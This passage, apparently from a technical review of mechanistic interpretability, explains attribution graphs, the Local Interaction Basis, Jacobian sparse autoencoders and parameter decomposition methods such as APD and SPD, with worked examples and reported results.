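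An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's coefficient times a weight, as with $z(d \cdot e')$, except that the weight also includes paths through the fixed attention patterns. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team prune each graph and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

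*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active.

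The team then tested the two-step explanation in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the state to find the capital. Templeton and colleagues had found intermediate concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet by ablating features, but this team could also use the graph to predict how the steps connect.

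Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model does. The published cases are successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. The method can fail where a safety researcher would most want it to work. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace what had led to the refusal.

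The graphs also become less reliable across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected version and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Individual steps in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains, unless an experiment on the model's output confirms the whole chain.

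### Attention and interference

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves Sharkey's third problem unsolved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It left out how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that information had affected the answer by changing where the model attended.

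Later that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of the features that produce them.

The fixed weights between features have a problem as well. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest weights led to unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer connections by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, by a measure of how often and how strongly the two are active together:

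$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

This gives up part of the original advantage, since the result again depends on a sample of text. It also misses cases where one feature keeps another switched off, because the two are rarely active together. The plain weights worked better within a narrow task. Among features active on two-digit sums, for example, one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5.

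Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions. Training is practical for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B that took 17 hours to train on eight H100 graphics cards. Researchers also still use separate transcoders for each layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, applies them to Qwen3 models.

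### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Weights can also help explain the features of ordinary autoencoders. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), first posted in January 2026, objects that the usual descriptions cover only when a feature is active. It compares each feature's two directions with adjacent parts of the model, without running any text.

Multiplying the encoder direction by the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens activate the feature. Multiplying the decoder direction by the output matrix gives the feature's logit weights for the next token, as in the one-layer model. An attention head gives every token a query and a key, and a token attends most to tokens whose keys match its query. Multiplying the decoder direction by the next layer's query matrix therefore shows whether the feature changes which tokens a token attends to, and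 multiplying it by the key matrix shows whether the feature changes how much attention the token receives.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as tied to output tokens if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B met these criteria, and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers were tied to output tokens, but over half in the last were. Features tied to input tokens were common at the start and nearly absent after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, both kinds were most common at both ends of the model.

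Ablation on real text supported the predictions. Removing a feature tied to output tokens changed its top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matching size. Removing features predicted from the weights to be important to a head's queries changed that head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features, based on the median in each test. For keys, the factor was at least 9. Liu and Deng ran these tests on the text that activates each feature most strongly, so the effects are probably smaller in ordinary use.

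Some features therefore matter because they direct attention, even if no list of tokens describes them. In Gemma 2, most of the features with the strongest influence on attention were not tied to output tokens, so keeping only features with a clear verbal meaning would discard many of them. But the weights give only a feature's direct effects on the output and the next attention layer. They leave out what the MLP layers do with the feature, which is the step that transcoders try to replace.

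## The Local Interaction Basis

Transcoders replace an MLP layer with a sparse substitute that is easier to follow. Another option is to keep the layer and choose the directions on either side of it so that each one affects only a few others. Apollo Research published two papers on this idea in May 2024. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) derived such directions from a theory about which changes to a network's parameters matter. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the method, which did fairly well on toy networks but mostly failed on language models.

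### Changes that leave a network's behaviour alone

A network is degenerate if many settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The individual weights are therefore partly arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good description of a network should be the same for every setting that produces the same behaviour.

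They expect trained networks to have much more of this freedom than the obvious cases, because of singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures the volume of parameter space in which the loss is within some small amount $\epsilon$ of its minimum. If the loss rises quadratically with $k$ of the parameters and does not depend on the rest, this volume shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{k/2}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The exponent is the learning coefficient, and twice the exponent is the effective parameter count, which here is $k$ regardless of how many parameters the network has. The theory predicts that training tends to find solutions with a low effective count, since they take up more of parameter space, and that these solutions do better on new data.

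Two directions that each leave the loss unchanged may change it when combined. With three parameters and a loss of $w_1^2$, you can change $w_2$ and $w_3$ freely, so the zero-loss region is a plane. With two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2w_2^2$, you can move away from zero along either axis without increasing the loss, but not along both at once. The zero-loss region is then a cross, and the two directions together provide only one degree of freedom.

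Singular learning theory assumes unlimited data and a network at a minimum of its loss. Neither assumption holds for real networks, so the team replaced the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and the original network on the training data. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss. They also kept $\epsilon$ at a fixed size, so that tiny differences in behaviour count as noise. The result depends on that size. For example, with a loss of $0.01w^2 + w^4$, the parameter $w$ counts as half a parameter when $\epsilon$ is well above 0.0001 and as a whole parameter when it is well below. How to choose $\epsilon$ is an open problem.

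### Three sources of freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures inside a network that create free directions, without claiming that the list is complete.

- **Linearly dependent activations.** Suppose the activity of neuron 3 equals the sum of the activities of neurons 1 and 2 on all the training data. A neuron in the next layer can then put more weight on 1 and 2, and equally less on 3, without any change in its total. Each such dependence frees one direction for every neuron in the next layer.
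- **Linearly dependent gradients.** A gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in a neuron's input. If the output depends on two neurons' inputs only through their sum, you can change the weights so that one input rises and the other falls by the same amount. In general, dependent gradients guarantee this freedom only for small changes.
- **ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.** Suppose two neurons with values $a$ and $b$ always switch on and off together. You can replace the second with a neuron that computes $a + b$, and the next layer can recover $b$ by subtraction. If all the neurons in a layer fire together, the layer amounts to a single matrix multiplication on the training data.

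Exact dependences are rare in a trained network, but near dependences leave the parameters nearly free.

The team also linked this freedom to sparse interactions. They proved that one can choose a description of a network of ReLU layers with at least one non-interacting pair of directions in adjacent layers for each degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronised ReLUs. But the construction requires exact dependences, so they needed a more practical method for real networks.

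### The original interaction basis

The practical method, the interaction basis, removes the freedom due to activations and gradients but doesn't deal with synchronised ReLUs. It starts from the curvature of the behavioural loss, which is zero along a free direction because the loss is flat there.

The effect of a weight on the output is the activity of the neuron it comes from times the gradient at the neuron it leads to. The team assumed that they could average the activations and the gradients separately, and that they could treat each layer on its own. These are strong assumptions, as they acknowledge. They reduce the problem to two tables for each layer:

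$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x a(x)\,a(x)^T, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^T J(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, and $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each entry of the activation. $G$ describes how the activations vary, and $M$ describes how strongly the output responds to each direction. The interaction basis is a set of directions in which $G$ and $M$ are both diagonal, leaving out directions with no variance or no effect on the output.

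If someone stretches or skews the layer's activation space and undoes the change in the next set of weights, the interaction basis stays the same, except for flipped signs and occasional ties. PCA lacks this property because stretching one axis changes which directions vary most.

The original version uses gradients of the network's final output. In their experiments, the researchers mostly used a local version, which needs less computation and takes gradients only as far as the next layer. The two versions differed little where they compared them. On one toy transformer, the local version needed 133 connections across the attention layer and the original needed 131, while both needed 82 across the MLP layer.

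### How the local version works

Bushnaq and colleagues first choose a series of layers, usually close together, such as those before and after each attention and MLP layer.

1. In each layer, subtract the average activation and rotate the rest onto its principal components. Drop the components with almost no variance.
2. Divide each remaining component by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and it gives every direction a variance of 1.
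3. In the final layer, skip the whitening and keep the principal components as they are. They are the starting point for the layers before.
4. In the layer before, compute the Jacobian for every input. Its entries are $J_{ij}(x) = \partial h_i/\partial u_j$, where the $u_j$ are the whitened activations of this layer and the $h_i$ are the finished directions of the next.
5. Stack the Jacobians for all the inputs into one tall table and rotate the activations onto its right singular vectors. The leading one is the direction in which a small step has the largest average effect on the next layer, measured by the root mean square. The next has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to it, and so on. The size of each effect is the singular value.
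6. Drop the directions whose singular value is close to zero, and multiply the others by their singular values, so that important directions get large coordinates.
7. Move back one layer and repeat from step 4.

Whitening gives the activations the same variance in every direction, so any rotation afterwards leaves the coordinates uncorrelated. The method can therefore use the gradients to pick the rotation that best separates the effects on the next layer.

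Calculating the Jacobians for a transformer takes a lot of computation because a token's activation can affect every later token. To reduce it, the team gave each token in the next layer a random sign, summed each direction's signed values over those tokens, and took the gradient of the sum. The unwanted cross terms cancel on average. Even so, the Jacobians for GPT2-small on 512,000 tokens took about 24 hours of GPU time.

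### An example with two directions

Take a layer with two whitened activations, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and suppose the next layer has two directions that depend on them as follows:

$$g_1 = u_1 + u_2, \qquad g_2 = 2u_1 - 2u_2$$

Each activation affects both outputs, so there are four connections. The Jacobian is the same for every input:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^TJ = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 \\ -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

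The right singular vectors of $J$ are the eigenvectors of $J^TJ$, which are the directions that this table only stretches. They give the new coordinates

$$v_1 = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The table stretches them by 8 and 2, so the singular values are $\sqrt{8} = 2\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$. In these coordinates, $g_1 = \sqrt{2}\,v_2$ and $g_2 = 2\sqrt{2}\,v_1$. Each output is now one coordinate multiplied by its singular value, so only two connections are left.

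PCA can't find these directions, because the whitened activations vary equally in all directions. It also can't identify directions that don't affect the outputs. If $g_2$ were $2u_1 + 2u_2$, both outputs would depend only on $u_1 + u_2$. The singular value of $v_1$ would then be zero, and the Local Interaction Basis would drop $v_1$, although the activations vary as much along it as along $v_2$.

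The example gives such a simple result because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are uncorrelated. In a network without nonlinear functions, the next layer's directions are always uncorrelated, and Bushnaq and colleagues prove that each direction then connects to exactly one in the next layer. With ReLUs or attention, the Jacobian changes from input to input, but the same rotation must be used for all of them. The Jacobian's singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any one input, but the team call their choice of rotation for a whole dataset a guess.

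### Interaction graphs, edge ablation and modules

The next step is to draw an interaction graph, with the new directions as nodes and the strengths of their interactions as edges. The gradient alone can be a poor measure of strength. Suppose an output rises with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 3, the gradient is zero, but setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

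Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activation. If $h$ is the activation in the new coordinates and $F$ is the function that turns it into the next layer's, the influence of direction $j$ on direction $i$ is

$$A_{ij}(x) = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}(\alpha h)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the influence is $3 \times \frac{1}{3} = 1$, which is the whole output. The influences of all the inputs always add up to the output, provided a zero input gives a zero output. The team rewrote their networks to meet this condition. Apollo Research's short post *Interpretability* explains that the team wanted a measure that simple counterexamples wouldn't defeat. Each edge in the graph is the root mean square of the influence over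 the dataset, so that positive and negative influences don't cancel.

To test how many edges a network needs, the team ablated them. To remove the edge from $j$ to $i$, they computed direction $i$ with $j$ set to zero, computed every other direction normally, and ran the rest of the network on the result. They removed the weakest edges first and searched for the smallest number of remaining edges that kept the network's performance above a chosen level. This method can overstate the number needed if a weak edge is important. It can also push the network into states that never occur normally, a common problem with ablation.

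The theory also gives a reason to expect modules, which are groups of directions that interact mostly with each other. If two groups don't interact, changing the parameters of one never affects which changes are free in the other, so their degrees of freedom add up in full. All else equal, a modular network therefore has a lower effective parameter count, and training should favour it. But the argument leaves out the parameters that connect the groups, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this omission could make it fail in real networks.

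The same theory suggests that the strengths of connections between groups add on a logarithmic scale. Two connections that are each 10 times as strong as the weakest one that matters would tie two groups together about as much as one connection 100 times as strong as the weakest. The team therefore took the logarithm of each edge's strength and used the Leiden algorithm, a standard clustering method, to look for groups with unusually strong edges inside them.

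### Results on modular addition

The first test used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Transformers tend to solve this problem by turning the numbers into angles, as on a clock face, and adding them. They then give each possible answer $a$ a score such as $\cos(2\pi(x + y - a)/113)$, which is highest for the right answer. They use several of these cosine waves, each with a different frequency, so researchers can check a direction by measuring how much of its variance comes from a single wave.

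Bushnaq and colleagues trained five of these transformers from different random starts and compared the Local Interaction Basis with principal component analysis (PCA). In each model, they checked by hand the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP layer, looking for ones that received input but didn't seem to affect anything later. Across all five models, they counted about 14 such directions with PCA and 3 with the Local Interaction Basis. PCA also kept many useless directions just before the output, but this is weaker evidence for the new method, because running PCA after the final linear step would avoid them.

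The new directions weren't consistently easier to interpret. The team took the ten most important directions in each layer and counted those with more than 90% of their variance in a single wave:

| Transformer | Local Interaction Basis | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |

The new method has a higher total, but only because of the last transformer.

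The interactions were somewhat sparser. In all five transformers, the new basis needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer to keep 99.9% accuracy. Across the MLP layer, it needed fewer edges in three transformers and more in two. The search for modules was unreliable. In the simplest model, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies after the team adjusted a setting of the clustering program. The modules in the other models were less clear.

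### Results on photographs

The second test used five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each network had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 47 to 48% of new photographs correctly. This is only a little better than the 41% a simple linear classifier gets from the pixels, so the networks probably relied on crude cues such as colour and brightness.

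Here the Local Interaction Basis did better than PCA in every layer of every network. In the network that the team describe in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

The strongest edges formed a path of single directions, one in each layer, that separated animals from vehicles. Given a random photograph of an animal and one of a vehicle, the direction in the last layer ranked them correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's own output. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

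The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, the team replaced the direction's value for each photograph with the average for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement was expected, because the replacement gives the network the correct category. But if the other 46% of the variance had carried important information, removing it should have hurt accuracy. The result is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, and that most of the remaining variation is noise.

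### Results on language models

The team then applied the method to GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. In GPT2-small, the four most important directions were easy to interpret, but they described only a token's position in the text. One picked out the first token, one grew steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves. Position explained about 97% of their variance. PCA found nearly the same four directions.

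Most of the rest were hard to interpret. Direction 105 in the middle of the model was most active on the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also on text that didn't fit the pattern. One end of direction 109 responded to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and the other end to the token "cos". Neither pattern described the text that activated the direction moderately. The team picked three more directions at random. Two had no clear meaning, and a label for the third fitted only one end of its range. The principal components were about as hard to interpret.

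The interaction graph wasn't much help either. The position directions influenced most of an attention layer's output, which is unsurprising because attention often depends on position. The other connections across attention and MLP layers were dense, and the team could make little sense of them.

Edge ablation gave similar results for the Local Interaction Basis and PCA. In GPT2-small, the team could remove 80 to 95% of the edges with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they regard as a large increase. If a layer has 768 directions on each side and keeps 10% of its edges, each direction still has about 77 inputs. The Local Interaction Basis needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, it needed fewer in every attention and MLP layer. The team found no modules in either model.

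In a post about the two papers, Apollo Research called this "mostly a negative result", which seems right. The new basis had a measurable advantage in one of the two language models, but this advantage didn't make the model any easier to understand.

### Too few directions?

The Local Interaction Basis rotates and rescales a space, so, like PCA, it can't produce more directions than the space has dimensions. The team chose this limit deliberately. They thought that language models might store features in superposition, or that the features might fit into an ordinary basis that isn't lined up with the neurons. They tested the second possibility because it was simpler and because, according to Apollo Research, they wanted a bet that didn't depend on the same assumption as other research. After the experiments, they suspected that the features of language models don't fit into an ordinary basis.

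The method would fail on features in superposition. For the toy models' pentagon of five features, PCA could return only an arbitrary pair of axes. Gradients don't help if the next layer responds to all five features equally often and equally strongly, because the average effect on that layer is the same in every direction. The singular values are then all equal, so the choice of axes is still arbitrary.

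But another assumption of the method could explain the failure. After whitening, every rotation gives uncorrelated coordinates, so the final directions are always uncorrelated over the dataset, even though real features are often correlated. For example, "animal" and "dog" occur together, so the Local Interaction Basis could not return both, even if the network had only those two features and a dimension for each. The waves in modular addition happen to be uncorrelated over the full set of number pairs, so success there is not evidence that the method can handle correlated features.

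The method also does not select for directions that are rarely active, which may be why its directions were so hard to interpret. In the Pythia experiments of 2023, sparse dictionaries with half as many entries as dimensions were about as easy to interpret as larger ones. So a short list of directions can be interpretable if the training rewards sparsity, although it leaves out part of the activation.

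A lack of data is a less likely explanation. The team computed the Jacobians for GPT2-small on only 500 sequences, compared with 50,000 for the PCA step. For TinyStories-1M, they used 50,000 sequences for the Jacobians, and the interactions did become sparser relative to PCA. But they didn't repeat the GPT2-small experiment with more data, because they thought even a similar improvement would be too small to be useful.

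A reader of Apollo Research's post suggested another cause for the failure. Attention uses a function called softmax to divide a token's attention among other tokens. When nearly all of it goes to one token, the softmax is saturated, and small changes to its inputs have almost no effect on its output. The gradients would then miss a connection that matters. The reply was that gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, and that sparse, overcomplete representations were the more likely cause.

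Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test this by applying the method to an overcomplete dictionary, and they didn't measure how it compares with sparse autoencoders. They mention in a footnote that autoencoder features seemed subjectively easier to interpret than their own. This impression is plausible because most of the GPT2-small directions were obscure, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or whether it comes from the number of directions.

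### Sparse Jacobians with larger dictionaries

A group at the University of Bristol later combined sparse interactions with overcomplete dictionaries. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK autoencoders together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP layer and one on its output $y$. They added a penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of learned features:

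$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for a single token has about a billion entries. But only $k$ features are active on each side, so with $k = 32$ there are 1,024 entries to compute. Training a pair this way took 72 minutes on the smallest model, about as long as training two ordinary autoencoders at 33 minutes each.

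In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, and the features scored about as well as ordinary ones on automated tests of interpretability. The Jacobians were also much sparser in the trained model than in a version with random weights, whereas automated description scores often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones.

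A Jacobian describes only small changes, so a feature with a near-zero entry might still have an effect when it changes a lot. Farnik and colleagues checked this by lowering active features, which had a typical value of 2.5, by 1. For 97.7% of the pairs of input and output features, the change in the output feature was almost exactly as large as the Jacobian predicted. Gradients are therefore probably a reliable guide to the interactions within an MLP layer.

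The experiment shows that an MLP layer in a language model can have sparse interactions if one describes it with the right directions. That fits the suspicion that the Local Interaction Basis had too few directions, but a larger dictionary isn't enough, since the ordinary autoencoders in the comparison were just as large and had far denser Jacobians. The penalty accounted for most of the difference in sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped that a suitable rotation would produce sparse interactions without a penalty. Nobody seems to have tried the same penalty on a basis with no more directions than dimensions, which would show how much the extra directions contribute.

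The Bristol method also covers only part of what the Local Interaction Basis was meant to do. It handles one MLP layer at a time and doesn't cover attention. It measures sparsity by counting connections on each token, among the few features active there, while the edges in Apollo's graphs are averages over a whole dataset. A feature could therefore have few connections on every token but many across the dataset. Farnik and colleagues found that the most strongly connected pairs of features were generally interpretable, but they consider interpreting them properly a hard problem and left it for future work.

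In January 2025, Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argued more broadly that methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find directions that explain the statistics of those activations, not the directions the network computes with. The Local Interaction Basis partly avoids this problem because it uses gradients to choose its directions. But it still describes each layer with a single set of directions, and different parts of a network may need different ones.

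For example, one part of the next layer might look up facts about Paris, while another only checks whether a word is a place name. If each city has its own direction, the second part connects to thousands of them. If the directions represent general properties, such as being a place or being French, the lookup for Paris connects to many properties. Either choice makes one of the two computations look complicated, even if it is simple in the weights. Members of the Apollo team later decomposed the weights themselves.

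## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Activations are the results of a computation, so a list of the directions they contain may not reveal how the network produced them. Several researchers who had worked on the Local Interaction Basis, including Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Stefan Heimersheim, therefore began decomposing the weights instead. With Lee Sharkey, they published their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025.

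*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a layer that only applies one fixed linear map, such as a rotation. A transcoder could describe this simple layer with a thousand features or a million, since narrower features make the code sparser. This is a case of feature splitting, and the activations provide no stopping point. The weights set a limit because any proposed parts have to add up to them.

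Braun and colleagues also think the weights could explain why features point in the directions they do. Bussmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that an autoencoder's feature for Albert Einstein points in a similar direction to features related to physics. Braun and colleagues suggest this is because the network applies the same physics-related machinery to all of them. A dictionary that lists Einstein as a separate entry leaves out this shared machinery.

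### Three conditions

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Removing those weights should change its output on a sentence about the sky but not on one about tax law. APD looks for parts that behave like this. It writes all the network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and searches for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each a full set of weights for the network. The components must add up to $\theta^*$, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input.

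Without the last condition, the search would have a useless solution. In AXRP's *41* (2025), a podcast episode about the method, Sharkey points out that a single component equal to the whole network adds up correctly. This solution also uses only one component per input.

Each condition has its own loss term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

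The first is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. In the second, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the $k$ components that matter most on input $x$, and $D$ measures how far the output with only those weights is from the normal output. In the third, $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$, and $p$ is between 0 and 1. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so the penalty favours components that do little and occupy few layers.

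### One input through the procedure

For example, the pentagon network from the toy models of superposition computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$, where each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. The natural candidates for its mechanisms are five copies of $W$, each keeping a different column and setting the rest to zero. Suppose an input contains only the third feature, with strength 0.8.

1. Run the original network. Before the bias, the third output reads 0.8, its two neighbours 0.25 and the far ones −0.65. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU leave 0.49 for the third output and zero for the others.
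2. Compute how fast each output changes with each weight, and multiply these rates by the weights in each component. This estimates the component's effect on the output, called its attribution. Only the component with the third column gets a high one. The other columns multiply inputs that are zero or feed outputs that the ReLU has switched off.
3. Keep the $k$ components with the highest attributions (here, $k = 1$) and run the network with only their weights. If the component is exactly the third column, the outputs are again 0.49 and zeros. If it has only nine tenths of that column, the third output is 0.34, and training strengthens it.
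4. Apply the simplicity loss to the component in use. A component that also contained the first column would give the same output here, but it would have rank 2, so the loss would push the extra column out.

The faithfulness loss keeps the sum of all the components close to $W$. A standard matrix method such as singular value decomposition could not find these five parts, because $W$ has only two rows and the method would therefore yield at most two parts.

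In practice, the team chose the most important components across a batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more components than others. In some experiments, they also trained the reduced network to match some hidden activations, to discourage it from reaching the right output by a different computation.

### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. On the pentagon and a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were too short, at 89% and 94% of the correct length. The coefficients in early autoencoders were similarly too small.

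The next network had learned to approximate $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, which forced it to spread each function over several neurons. The team gave APD 130 components, more than the 100 needed, because some die in training, and it found one for each function. To check this, they removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also computed part of a second function, so removing them could cause large errors when that function was needed.

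They then split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, which a dictionary for a single layer can't find, although more of the components mixed two functions than before the split.

These results show that the idea can work, but APD was impractical. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case the memory needed grows with the square of the number of weights. APD was also very sensitive to $k$, and choosing a sensible $k$ requires knowing roughly how many mechanisms each input uses.

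### Random masks instead of a fixed number

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the most troublesome parts of the procedure. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^T$$

A subcomponent reads from the direction $V_c^l$ and writes to the direction $U_c^l$. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix therefore takes 1,536 numbers, instead of the 589,824 in a full matrix of that size. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Researchers later have to group the subcomponents that work together.

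SPD also drops $k$ and the attributions. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The procedure then draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

A needed subcomponent, with an importance of one, always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of zero can have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the network with these altered weights to give the original output, and a penalty on $|g|^p$, where $g$ is the predicted importance, pushes the importances down. As in APD, the subcomponents must also add up to the original weights.

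The random amounts matter because deleting every unimportant component would allow false decompositions. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a single weight of 1. A false decomposition could have a separate component with a weight of 1 for each of ten contexts, plus an eleventh with a weight of −9 that is never marked as important. The weights still add up to 1, and if the unimportant components are deleted, the one left in each context gives the right output. But if the other ten are randomly masked instead, the total could be anywhere between −8 and 10, so this decomposition fails a test that a single component with a weight of 1 passes.

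| Toy network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The table gives the average cosine similarity to the true columns and the ratio of lengths, which should both be 1. SPD nearly eliminated the shrinkage because its penalty applies to the importances, not the weights.

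The team also gave the pentagon network an extra layer, which passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged. It is a small version of the linear layer that a transcoder could split without limit. SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for the layer, the fewest that can add up to its weights. APD failed on this network.

On the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD and SPD both split the neurons' input weights by function, but they disagreed about the output weights. APD divided these into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all in use whatever the input, which amounts to one operation of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's split was wrong, probably because of a badly chosen $k$. This is a useful warning, because one part per function had looked like the kind of tidy result researchers hope to find.

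SPD also handled a three-layer version, which had been too hard for APD, though the results for the deeper networks depended on the random seed. The importance penalty still needed tuning, because too strong a penalty broke the single operation into about 100 pieces. The authors later traced most of this splitting to an error that let masks become negative.

### The first whole language model

By 2026, researchers had tried SPD on one layer of GPT-2 small but not on a complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer transformer that the team had trained on the Pile. The decomposition covered 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, all but the token embeddings. Several members of the team now worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

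Random masks were too weak a test for a language model. Most random combinations do little harm, so training can miss rare combinations that ruin the output. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a second optimiser that searches for the most damaging masks, and trains the decomposition to preserve the output under them.

The other main change is a penalty on subcomponents that are needed often. A subcomponent needed on $s$ tokens in a batch receives a penalty proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. The team had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs. One subcomponent needed on 512 tokens receives a penalty of about 4,600 units, while two that each do one of the jobs on 256 tokens receive about 4,100 in total. The penalty therefore favours separating the jobs, whereas the ordinary importance penalty is the same either way.

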